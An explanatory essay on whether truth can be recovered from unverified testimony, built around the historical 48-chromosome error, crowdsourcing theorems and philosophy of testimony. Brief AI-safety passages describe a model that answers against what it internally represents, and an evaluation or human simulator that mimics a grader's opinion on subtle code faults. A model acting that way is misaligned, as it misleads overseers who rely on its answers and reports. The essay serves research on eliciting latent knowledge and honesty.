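# Can truth be recovered from what people say? Identifying truth in human testimony without verified facts

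## What is said, what is believed and what is true

Testimony is what people say or write about the world, and most human knowledge rests on it. Few readers have measured the distance to the Moon or counted the chromosomes in a cell; they learned the figures, directly or indirectly, from someone who had. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on testimony even more heavily, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. People usually write what they believe, but many of them can share the same false belief. Can a learner that sees only unverified statements distinguish what is true from what speakers believe or what most of them agree on?

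The question matters in practice for AI safety. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an advanced system may know things about its surroundings that its developers do not, and that they would like to learn by asking it. An answer that repeats what the developers already think would be of little use to them.

### The case of the 48 chromosomes

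From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists agreed that a human cell has 48 chromosomes, the thread-like bodies that carry the genes. The correct number is 46. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) describes how the error developed. In 1912 de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in the testis and 48 in the ovary. Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and in 1921 settled on 48 for both sexes, although he remarked in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies over the next 33 years confirmed 48.

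The correction came from better slides. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, grew lung cells from four human embryos and used the drug colchicine to accumulate dividing cells. They then briefly treated the cells with a dilute solution to scatter the chromosomes, and squashed the cells flat. They counted 46 chromosomes in all but 4 of 265 cells. They also report that another group in Sweden had repeatedly counted 46 in human liver cells the previous spring, but had suspended its study because it could not find "all the 48".

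In 1950 biologists said and believed that humans had 48 chromosomes, but the true number was 46. What people say can also differ from what they believe. A student who doubted the textbook might still have written 48 in an examination to get the mark. Statements can also leave out evidence. The liver group's counts supported 46, but the group did not publish them at the time, so the literature contained less evidence for 46 than researchers had found.

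A *report* is a statement that we treat as evidence of what a speaker said, without assuming that it is true. A 1950 textbook's sentence about 48 chromosomes is a report, even though its claim is false. A *shared error* is a mistake that many speakers make because they have a common source, common evidence or a common bias. All three probably contributed to the count of 48. Later researchers had learned the number from earlier ones, the older techniques made exact counts extremely difficult, and anyone who expected 48 had a reason to keep looking after finding 46. If 40 studies each had an independent, even chance of error, all 40 would be wrong about once in a trillion times. The agreement on 48 was therefore much weaker evidence than 40 independent observations would have been.

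Taking a majority vote of cells instead of studies would not have helped much. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* gives the counts that Hsu, one of the discoverers of the scattering technique, published in 1952. He counted 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and the correct number, 46, in only 11.

An *anchor* is a claim whose truth has been settled by something other than testimony, such as a measurement or a checked proof. Tjio and Levan counted 46 chromosomes in human lung cells under a microscope, so for them that count was an anchor. (They held back from extending it to the whole species until someone had carefully checked human germ cells. Ford and Hamerton confirmed the number almost at once.) For a learner that has only the text of their paper, the same count is one more report, and at least 40 others contradict it. The learner can use it as an anchor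 only if someone with access to the evidence marks it as settled and the learner has grounds for relying on the mark. The Scientist AI proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues is one attempt to give a model such anchors.

### What unlimited data can and cannot settle

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model assumes in order to explain observations. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the predicted place. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer and their instruments. For a learner that has only reports, both the truth of a claim and the belief of the person who made it are latent.

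Some latent variables cannot be worked out from the data, however much there is. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind in hand would leave only one possible value for it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls two values observationally equivalent if both are compatible with everything such data could reveal. Identification fails if two different values are equivalent. Having too small a sample is a separate problem. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) describes identification as the study of what one can learn from data, and statistical inference as the study of how to learn it.

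A small example makes the difference plain. Suppose two sealed boxes weigh *a* and *b* kilograms, and the only scale available weighs them together. The readings hover around 10. More readings pin down the total as closely as anyone could wish, but they never show how the weight divides between the boxes, because for any amount *q*

(*a* + *q*) + (*b* − *q*) = *a* + *b*.

Box weights of 3 and 7 kilograms predict the same readings as weights of 4 and 6. We can therefore identify the sum from the readings, but not the individual weights. Since a weight can't be negative, we can still tell that each box weighs between 0 and 10 kilograms.

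One way to get a definite answer is to weigh one box by itself, which settles both weights. Another is to assume something, for instance that the boxes weigh the same, and conclude that each weighs 5 kilograms. But the scale measured only the total, so the division in the second case comes from the assumption. *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used statistics program Stan, works through the same algebra. If the analyst gives both unknowns the same bell-shaped prior (a statement of which values are plausible before any data arrive), the most probable answer falls where the two are equal, whatever the real division. Lewbel says that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data came about. A single confident answer from a statistical method therefore doesn't prove that the data determined it.

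Testimony can have the same structure as the boxes. Write

reported number = true number + shared error.

When a literature repeats the number 48, the true number could be 48 with no shared error, or 46 with a shared error of 2. Additional textbooks average out individual authors' mistakes but do not change the shared error. Trusting the consensus therefore means assuming that the shared error is zero.

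Real testimony is more varied than one number repeated, however. Speakers disagree, use different methods, and occasionally record something awkward, as Painter did about his best cells. Such patterns might sometimes rule out one of the two explanations, so the sum doesn't show that testimony can never reveal truth. Whether it can depends on how much of the pattern the learner sees and on what it may assume about how speakers go wrong.

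### How a language model learns from reports

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable internal values. In training it receives a stretch of text with the next word held back (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and it computes a probability for every possible continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the internal values so as to raise the probability of the word that in fact came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of

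−log *p*(next word | preceding words)

over an enormous body of text.

That formula does not include truth. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to 48 as the number of human chromosomes when the text is a genetics textbook from 1950, and to 46 when it is one from 1990. To do well on both, the model has to infer from the context what sort of writer produced the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts an argument that this first stage of training inclines models to adopt the role of whoever wrote the text. Models also pick up the writers' misconceptions. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, which could tell its users that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

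Knowledge of the world can also help a model predict text, since much text records facts such as match results, rainfall or worked sums. The same training could therefore produce two kinds of system. An *opinion model* explains text by what people believe or would say. A *truth-tracker* gives answers that follow the truth, even where people are wrong. The two give the same answers on most of what people write about, because people are right about a great deal.

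Commercial chatbots are trained further, with people or other programs grading their answers, and the ambiguity can remain after that too. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct. If every label in the training set is right, a model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts what the engineer would say both score perfectly. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an evaluation simulator, and an older name for it is human simulator. It is an opinion model in the sense used here.

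Answers are not the only thing one can examine. While a model processes a text it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads some property of the text from them. In a common form it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and sorts the text into one class if the total is positive and into the other if it is negative:

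*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* > 0.

To build a truth probe, researchers usually run the model on statements labelled true or false, fit the probe's weights to predict those labels from the model's activations, and then test the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in activation space, which is why researchers call it a "truth direction".

Probes are appealing because they might find a record of what is true inside a model whose written answers follow opinion. But if every true statement in the labelled set is also one that most people accept, a probe for acceptance fits the labels just as well as a probe for truth, so a successful probe doesn't show which of the two it found. A study's definition of truth may also include false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a statement as truthful if it agrees with world knowledge or with a source in the surrounding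 text, and that source may be fictional. World knowledge can also be wrong, as it was in 1950, when the accepted number of human chromosomes was 48.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes. Evans and colleagues write the two as logical conditions, together with a third that connects them. For every statement *S*:

- truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true;
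- honest: if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*;
- undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it says what it believes and what it believes is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Textbook writers in 1950 honestly reported that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. Someone who believed the number was 48 but wrote 46 to mislead a rival would have been truthful but dishonest, though such cases are rarer.

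Friedl and colleagues define honesty a little differently, as giving the answer the speaker considers most probable. A biologist might think there is a 40 percent chance that the answer is 46, a 35 percent chance that it is 47 and a 25 percent chance that it is 48. By this definition 46 would be the honest answer, although few people would say the biologist believed it. The difference matters for questions on which a system has only weak evidence.

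It is not obvious what "belief" means for a language model. Evans and colleagues take no firm position, but they expect a good way of ascribing beliefs to identify those that predict what the system does where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word, in inverted commas, to distinguish dishonesty, which is asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes", from incompetence, which is failing to form accurate "beliefs".

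These failures need different remedies. If a model's activations represent the human chromosome count as 46 but it answers 48, a reliable probe could expose the mismatch. If the activations also represent 48, there is no mismatch to expose, and an honest answer repeats the shared error. An opinion model might represent very accurately who believes what about chromosomes without representing the actual number, so making it honest would not make it informative about the world.

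### Three questions that are easy to run together

Identifiability is the question of whether reports determine which claims are true. The answer depends on the data and the assumptions about speakers, regardless of the learner. It takes the form of a theorem about whether unlimited reports from speakers who err in a specified way leave only one possibility for which claims are true.

Even if the reports contain enough information to separate truth from opinion, a model trained on them may not represent truth separately. Training rewards good prediction, and a model may predict well without ever doing the calculation that would separate truth from shared error. It is also trained on a finite amount of text. Conversely, a model might represent truth even if the reports don't contain enough information to identify it. Its design might bias it towards certain explanations, and those might happen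 to be true, much as assuming equal boxes gives the right weights when the boxes happen to be equal. Nobody could tell from the reports alone that this had happened.

Even if a model represents truth separately from opinion, researchers may not be able to find that representation without labels. Labels come from people, and where people share an error, the labels are likely to contain it. Researchers have therefore tried unsupervised truth probes, methods that search a model's activations without any examples marked true or false. These methods have to distinguish truth from every other property that divides statements into two groups, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not" or whether most people would agree with it.

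## Theorems on sources that err independently

Statisticians have proved that when sources make their mistakes independently of one another, a learner can work out how reliable each source is without checking any claims. The learner needs only to know which sources agree with each other and how often. One ambiguity remains, however many reports the learner has.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Medical records contain mistakes, and often nobody can find out what the correct entry was. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct entries. Their model has become a standard tool in crowdsourcing, where many annotators label the same pictures or sentences and someone has to combine their answers. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise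 Co-occurrences*, call it a simplified version of reality but the workhorse of the field.

In the model, every claim has a true answer, which is a latent variable, and each source has its own error rates. For yes/no claims, these are the rates at which the source denies true claims and affirms false ones. A cautious doctor might almost never diagnose a disease that is absent, but miss a third of the real cases. When there are more than two possible answers, the two rates become a table, the source's *confusion matrix*, which gives the probability of each reply for each true answer.

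The model also assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Suppose we already know that a patient has the disease. Then learning that one doctor missed it should not change our estimate of the chance that another doctor missed it too. In symbols, for a true answer *y* and replies *x*₁ to *x*ₘ from *m* sources,

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) = Σ *P*(*y*) *P*(*x*₁ | *y*) … *P*(*x*ₘ | *y*),

where the sum runs over the possible true answers. The doctors' replies will still match more often than they would by luck, because the doctors are examining the same patient. The assumption excludes shared errors, such as the count of 48 chromosomes, and the next section takes up theorems for sources that make them. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest that the assumption may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or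 who drew on independent information.

Whether reports can determine the sources' error rates depends first on how many independent frequencies they supply. Two yes/no sources can produce four pairs of replies, whose frequencies add up to 1, so even unlimited data give only three independent frequencies. These can't determine the model's five unknowns, which are the share of claims that are true and two error rates for each source. Three sources produce eight patterns of reply, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. In general, *m* sources give 2ᵐ − 1 independent frequencies for 2*m* + 1 unknowns, so four sources give fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns.

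Having at least as many equations as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient, because some equations may be redundant. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, recall an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with four yes/no sources and three hidden states. The model has 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies, but the frequencies it can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data. With three sources and claims that are either true or false, one therefore has to do the algebra to see whether the seven equations are enough.

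### Three sources and no answer key

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo each judge a very long list of claims, half of them true. Ada is right 90 percent of the time, Ben 80 percent and Cleo 70 percent. Each is equally accurate on true and false claims, and their errors are independent. The learner is given their replies and all of these facts except the three accuracies.

Write +1 when someone affirms a claim and −1 when they deny it, and give the truth the same code. If we multiply Ada's reply by the truth, we get +1 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong, and the average over the list is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Call this her value, *v*. In general

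*v* = 2 × accuracy − 1,

so Ben's value is 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.4. Someone who flipped a coin would have a value of 0, and someone who was always wrong would have −1.

The learner cannot do this multiplication because it never sees the truth, but it can multiply Ada's replies by Ben's. They give the same reply when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of claims. The average product of their replies is therefore 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. This equals 0.8 × 0.6, the product of their values, because each reply is the truth multiplied by an independent error, and the truth multiplied by itself is always 1.

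| Pair | Share of claims on which they agree | Average product of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Now the learner can isolate Ada. Multiplying the two products that involve her, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels Ben and Cleo:

*v*(Ada)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

Her value is therefore 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then Ben's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, and the learner has recovered all three accuracies correctly. It could not have done this with only Ada and Ben, because their average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.98 and 0.75 as well as it fits 0.9 and 0.8.

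The method doesn't depend on the balanced list or the even-handed errors. Parisi and colleagues prove a more general formula. Let *b* be the share of true claims minus the share of false ones, and let each source's accuracy be the average of its accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims. Subtract each source's average reply from its replies before multiplying. The average product for two sources, their covariance, is then

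*v*₁*v*₂(1 − *b*²).

In the example *b* is 0 and the last factor disappears. If *b* is unknown, that factor shrinks all the covariances by the same unknown proportion, so the learner can rank the sources but can't yet tell how accurate they are. The remaining information is in the average product of all three replies, again after subtracting each source's average. This average product equals −2*b*(1 − *b*²)*v*₁*v*₂*v*₃. Squaring it and dividing by the product of the three covariances gives 4*b*²/(1 − *b*²), which determines the size of *b* but not its sign. The covariances then give the sizes of the values, and the average replies separate each source's two error rates.

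Error rates tell the learner how much weight to give each reply. A reply from a source with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 for Ada, 4 for Ben and 7/3 for Cleo. If all three affirm a claim, the odds that it is true are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1. If Ada affirms it and the other two deny it, the odds are 27 to 28, nearly even, although the vote is two to one against her. If Ada's accuracy were 95 percent, the odds would be about two to one in her favour, and the learner would be right to overrule the majority. So a learner with nothing but reports can do better than repeat the consensus. With unlimited claims it can learn the error rates exactly, but it still can't be certain about each claim, because it has only three fallible replies to judge it by.

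A fourth source also allows a check on the assumptions. Let Dan be right 60 percent of the time, so that his value is 0.2. His average products with Ada, Ben and Cleo are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08. There are three ways to divide four people into two pairs, and if the model holds, multiplying the two pairs' figures gives the same result each time:

0.48 × 0.08 = 0.32 × 0.12 = 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.0384.

If data clearly violate this rule, something in the model is wrong, but data that obey it may still have errors that are not independent given the truth. For example, answers from four people who all follow the same mistaken opinion, each with their own slips, can obey the rule. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, objects that methods in this tradition for inferring true labels often rely on strong, untestable assumptions. His own method assumes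 that annotators' errors depend on neither the true label nor the text. He offers a test of this assumption, but it requires the researcher to label some items personally.

### The label swap

The learner still has to choose between 0.8 and −0.8 for Ada's value. If it is −0.8, then Ben's is −0.6 and Cleo's is −0.4, so the three accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. All three people would then be wrong most of the time, and every claim that looked probably true would probably be false.

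Both versions predict the same data. Take the pattern in which all three affirm a claim. With the original accuracies its frequency is

½ (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) + ½ (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.255,

where the first term comes from true claims and the second from false ones. With the swapped accuracies the two terms change places and the sum stays the same. This holds for every pattern, and for any number of sources. If the list is unbalanced, the share of true claims and the share of false claims trade places as well. A *label swap* is this remaining ambiguity: the method has sorted the claims into two groups and worked out how the sources respond to each, but it can't tell which group is the true one.

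Statisticians rarely worry that the hidden groups can be identified only up to a relabelling. Allman and colleagues consider this good enough for most practical purposes, and they mention the use of such models to classify bacteria. A microbiologist who has found two kinds of bacteria can call either one A, but someone who has sorted claims into two groups to decide which to believe needs to know which group contains the true ones.

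### How far the result extends

A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal covers claims with any number of possible answers. Arrange the frequencies of all combinations of replies in a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with one axis for each of three sources. For each source, write a table with one row for each possible true answer, listing how often the source gives each reply when that answer is correct. The *Kruskal rank* of a table is the largest number *k* such that, whichever *k* rows one picks, none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Allman and colleagues show that if there are *r* possible true answers, all of which occur, and the ranks of the three tables satisfy

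*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2,

then the array determines the three tables and the frequency of each true answer, up to a relabelling of the answers.

For true and false claims *r* is 2, so the ranks must add up to 6. A table with two rows has a rank of at most 2, so each of the three sources' tables must have rank 2. A source's table has rank 2 whenever the source replies differently, on average, to true and false claims. If Cleo flips a coin instead of judging, the two rows of her table are identical, its rank is 1 and the theorem no longer applies. The worked example also fails in this case, because two of the pairwise products become 0 and the formula for Ada's value becomes 0 divided by 0.

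Allman and colleagues call such results *generic*, because the settings at which they fail make up a vanishingly small part of all possible settings. That is less reassuring with finite data. Over 1,000 claims, chance alone typically moves an average product by about 0.03, so a source whose true figure is 0.02 is hard to tell from a coin toss. Their theorems also take the number of hidden groups as given. For testimony, this means assuming that truth and falsehood are the only hidden division the sources respond to. More groups require more yes/no sources. Three sources are enough for two groups, and five for three or four.

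Kruskal's theorem uses the joint replies of three sources, which are hard to collect. Annotators usually label only part of a dataset, and few items may have replies from the same three people. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore work with pairs. For yes/no claims, three sources taken in pairs supply only six numbers (how often each says yes, and how often each pair says yes together). There are seven unknowns, so recovering them requires a further assumption.

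They assume that some annotators are very good. In the simplest version, for every possible answer there is at least one annotator who never gives that answer when a different one is correct. If the task is to recognise breeds of dog, someone must never call another breed a beagle, someone must never call another breed a poodle, and so on. The learner need not know who these people are, and a version of the theorem lets them make occasional mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues also prove a result that allows less perfect annotators but needs two separate groups of them, each with enough skill spread across all the answers. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) calls this requirement restrictive and shows that one such group is enough if the learner can fill in the counts for pairs of annotators who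 never labelled the same items.

The result for pairs requires some sources to be close to perfect on at least one answer, while the result for three-way data allows poor sources as long as they are not useless. The requirement for pairs is harder to be confident about when the sources are strangers. Both results recover the answers only up to a reordering of the labels, because someone who says "true" only of true claims and someone who says "true" only of false ones leave the same pattern in the data.

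### Why suppose that most sources beat chance?

Parisi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most sources do better than chance. In the example, it would be enough to know that Ada does, because the signs of the three values are tied together, so Ben and Cleo must then beat chance too. On an unbalanced list, knowing whether true claims outnumber false ones would also resolve the ambiguity. A single verified claim would very nearly resolve it. If someone has measured a claim and found it to be true, the probability that Ada, Ben and Cleo all affirm it is 0.504 under the original accuracies and 0.006 under the swapped ones, a ratio of 84 to 1.

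The learner has to get each of these facts from somewhere other than the reports, and its confidence in that fact limits how confident it can be in what it concludes from them. Suppose it is 60 percent sure that the sources beat chance and gives the swapped version the other 40 percent. If it initially thought a claim equally likely to be true or false, the claim's probability cannot rise above 60 percent however many independent sources affirm it, because under the swapped version the same unanimity shows that the claim is false. If the learner is evenly divided between the two versions, unanimity leaves the claim at 50 percent.

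Philosophers have long argued about whether a hearer may assume that people tend to speak the truth. David Hume thought that the hearer needs evidence for this assumption. He wrote in 1748 that our confidence in testimony comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" and from seeing that facts usually match what witnesses report (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*). If a friend says that he has a new puppy, we can go to his house and look. After enough such visits, we have grounds for believing him the next time. In the terms used here, these checks are anchors, and Hume would use them to fix the sign.

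The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out a serious difficulty that C. A. J. Coady raised for this view in 1992. Hardly anyone has checked more than a tiny fraction of what they accept about history, medicine or biology, and many apparent checks consist of asking somebody else, whose word then needs checking too. Some of Hume's successors answer that we need evidence only about this speaker on this kind of subject, rather than about testimony in general. That works well when a friend says she has a puppy, because we can visit and see it. It helps much less with the number of human chromosomes, and a learner that has only reports cannot check any of them firsthand.

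Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that children believe what people tell them before they have any evidence that people are reliable, and that experience later teaches them to be more careful. If trust were a conclusion from experience, he argued, it would be weakest in childhood and grow with age, but we observe the reverse. His modern followers hold that we may believe a speaker unless we have some reason not to. The usual objection is that this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines finding a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, that describes events on their home planet. We have no reason to doubt it, but we also don't know whether aliens keep honest diaries or whether the marks mean what they seem to mean. Lackey concludes that a hearer needs some positive reason to believe, though others don't share her intuition.

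Reid expected experience to correct misplaced trust, but a learner that has only reports can correct only some of it. The learner may well discover that one speaker disagrees with the rest, and trust that speaker less. But if it starts by falsely assuming that most sources beat chance, no later report will correct that assumption, because the swapped version predicts all the same reports. Reid's principle might make the learner's trust reasonable, but the learner still can't find out whether that trust is misplaced.

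Coady himself defended an argument that would make the checking unnecessary. He took it from Donald Davidson, who asked how an interpreter could understand a completely unknown language. The interpreter has to match what people say with what is going on around them, which is possible only if they are mostly right about it. Suppose the islanders we are studying say a certain word only when it is dry. We would translate the word as "dry" rather than conclude that it means "rain" and that they are always mistaken about the weather. Coady argued that no one could understand a community's reports if most of them were false.

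The argument applies directly to the label swap, in which Ada affirms false claims 90 percent of the time and denies true ones just as often. An interpreter who met her would suspect that he had confused her words for yes and no. If Coady and Davidson are right, any body of testimony that makes sense is mostly true, and the learner may choose the positive sign without checking any of the claims.

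The conclusion probably does not reach as far as the learner needs. Words get their meanings largely from everyday situations in which speaker and interpreter can both see what is happening. Biologists were wrong about the chromosome count, but everybody still understood them because they used "chromosome" and "48" correctly in plenty of other sentences. Elizabeth Fricker objects to treating testimony as a single category, since people are far more reliable on some subjects than on others. Her objection also applies to the statistical model, which gives each source the same error rates on every claim. A sign that the learner has fixed from remarks about the weather carries over to cell biology only if the speakers are right more often than chance there too. The interpreter also uses his own beliefs to judge whether the islanders are right, so he will mistake any error he shares with them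 for a truth.

### Agreement among worthless witnesses

Philosophers also dispute whether agreement among reports can be evidence when no single report is evidence by itself. In 1946 C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may count for little, but the witnesses could have told so many different false stories that they are very unlikely to agree unless the story is true. Lewis added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows this is unnecessary, because agreement among independent witnesses would eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

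Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts, Michael Huemer gave the first argument in 1997 and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. The proof is short. Let *A* be a claim whose probability is neither 0 nor 1, and let *E*₁ to *E*ₙ be the events that witnesses 1 to *n* each assert it. Suppose that each report alone is worthless, so that for every witness *i*

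*P*(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = *P*(*A*).

Bayes's theorem states that *P*(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = *P*(*E*ᵢ | *A*) *P*(*A*) / *P*(*E*ᵢ). The two equations together give *P*(*E*ᵢ | *A*) = *P*(*E*ᵢ). The witness is thus as likely to assert *A* when it is true as in general, and therefore as likely to assert it when it is false:

*P*(*E*ᵢ | *A*) = *P*(*E*ᵢ | not *A*).

Now suppose that the reports are independent given that *A* is true, and also independent given that it is false. The probability that all the witnesses assert *A* is then the product of their separate probabilities. Since each factor is the same in both cases, so is the product:

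*P*(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ | *A*) = *P*(*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ | not *A*).

Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of these two probabilities. Here the ratio is 1, so the probability of *A* does not change, however many witnesses there are.

These witnesses are the coin-flippers for whom Kruskal's condition fails. If two witnesses each pick one of ten suspects at random, the chance that both name the butler is 1 in 100 whether or not he is guilty, so their agreement is not evidence of his guilt. BonJour's reasoning seems persuasive because we imagine that the witnesses might have seen the crime. But if there is some chance that a witness is reporting what he saw, and the chance that he is lying doesn't offset it, then his report alone makes the butler's guilt a little more likely.

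William Roche defends BonJour by interpreting his witness without credibility as one whose word leaves the claim at even odds, *P*(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = 0.5, whatever its probability was before. With ten equally likely suspects, however, such a witness raises the probability of the butler's guilt from 10 percent to 50 percent. A second independent witness of the same quality raises it to 90 percent. Agreement raises the probability this much because each report is already strong evidence.

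Testimony from barely reliable witnesses also adds up. If a witness to a yes/no matter is right 55 percent of the time, their testimony multiplies the odds that their answer is true by 11/9, or about 1.2. Twenty such witnesses who independently agree multiply the odds by about 55.

How well the statements fit together cannot replace information about the witnesses. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson soon afterwards, proved that no measure of coherence based only on the statements' probabilities can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Huemer questions the premises of these proofs in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). In one of his examples, two people who assert a claim independently provide more evidence than one person who asserts it twice, even though the statements are identical.

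Huemer has also withdrawn his 1997 objection. He now thinks that independence given the truth is too strict a reading of what BonJour meant. The requirement was meant to exclude witnesses who copy each other, so it is enough that one witness's assertion of a false claim doesn't make the other more likely to assert it. Under this weaker condition, agreement can be evidence even if each report alone is worthless. Suppose that when *A* is true, the two witnesses either both assert it or both stay silent, with equal probability, and that when *A* is false, each independently asserts it half the time. Each witness then asserts *A* half the time whether or not it is true, so one assertion is no evidence. But both assert it with probability 1/2 if it is true and 1/4 if it is false, so joint assertion doubles the odds of *A*.

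Joint silence also doubles the odds, which is absurd for anything we would call testimony, and Huemer shows that his weaker condition always has a consequence of this kind. He therefore also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness does *not* assert it. This removes the absurdity, but such a report does raise the probability before we have heard from the other witness, because the other witness may still agree. Each report then has some credibility of the kind that Lewis required. The hearer must also know that the witnesses agree on true claims more often than on false ones, and the same reports fit the opposite assumption if true and false are swapped.

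## Theorems on shared error and on models of opinion

If biologists all learned the chromosome count from one textbook, their errors about it are not independent, but their mistakes in copying the number may still be. In that case the mathematics of independent sources still applies, with the textbook's answer in place of the truth. The learner finds out exactly how reliably each person repeats the textbook.

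### A popular belief that may be false

Suppose there is a popular belief about each yes/no question on a long list, and it is "yes" for half of them. Each speaker reports the popular belief correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the other speakers. In model A, the popular belief is always true. In model B, it is true 80 percent of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no".

Consider one question to which *k* of *n* speakers answer "yes". If the popular belief is "yes", *k* speakers reported it correctly and the others slipped. If it is "no", those *k* speakers slipped and the others were correct. The probability of this particular set of reports is therefore

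½ × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ + ½ × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The calculation for model A is now complete. Model B needs one more step, because each term covers some questions on which the popular belief is true and some on which it is false. Speakers repeat a false belief as reliably as a true one, so each term splits into 80 percent and 20 percent of itself, and the two parts add up to the original term. Models A and B therefore give every possible set of reports the same probability.

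Models A and B give different probabilities that a claim is true. If three speakers affirm a claim, the odds in both models that it is the popular belief are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 0.9986. In model A this is also the probability that the claim is true. In model B the claim is true if it is popular and the popular belief is right, or if it is unpopular and the popular belief is wrong. The probability that it is true is therefore 0.8 × 0.9986 + 0.2 × 0.0014, or about 0.80.

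| Speakers who all affirm the claim | Probability that it is true, model A | Probability that it is true, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| 10 | more than 0.999999 | 0.800 |

As the number of speakers grows, the probability that a claim everyone affirms is true approaches 1 in model A and 0.80 in model B. More questions do not help to choose between the models either, because both predict the same reports on every question. A learner that starts with equal confidence in the two models will still have equal confidence in them after a billion questions, and will assign a probability of 0.9 to a claim that everyone affirms.

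The learner also cannot find out from the reports that the figure in model B should be 80 percent. Call the share of popular beliefs that are true *q*. The formula for the reports does not contain *q*, so any value from 0 to 1 fits them equally well, whereas independent errors left only two possibilities. At *q* = 0 every popular belief is false, which is the label swap. Assuming that speakers beat chance resolved the label swap, but here it only narrows the range. A speaker is right about the world with probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which exceeds one half exactly when *q* does, so the learner can conclude only that more than half of popular beliefs are true.

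The 90 percent and the independent slips make the arithmetic easy, but the result doesn't depend on them. Write *b* for the popular belief, *t* for the truth and *R* for all the reports. In general

*P*(*R*) = Σ *P*(*b*) *P*(*t* | *b*) *P*(*R* | *b*, *t*),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *b* and *t*. Suppose that the truth affects what people say only through the popular belief, so that

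*P*(*R* | *b*, *t*) = *P*(*R* | *b*).

For each *b*, the probabilities *P*(*t* | *b*) then sum to 1 and drop out of the formula, so an opinion model fits the reports exactly as well as a truth-tracker, however many reports there are.

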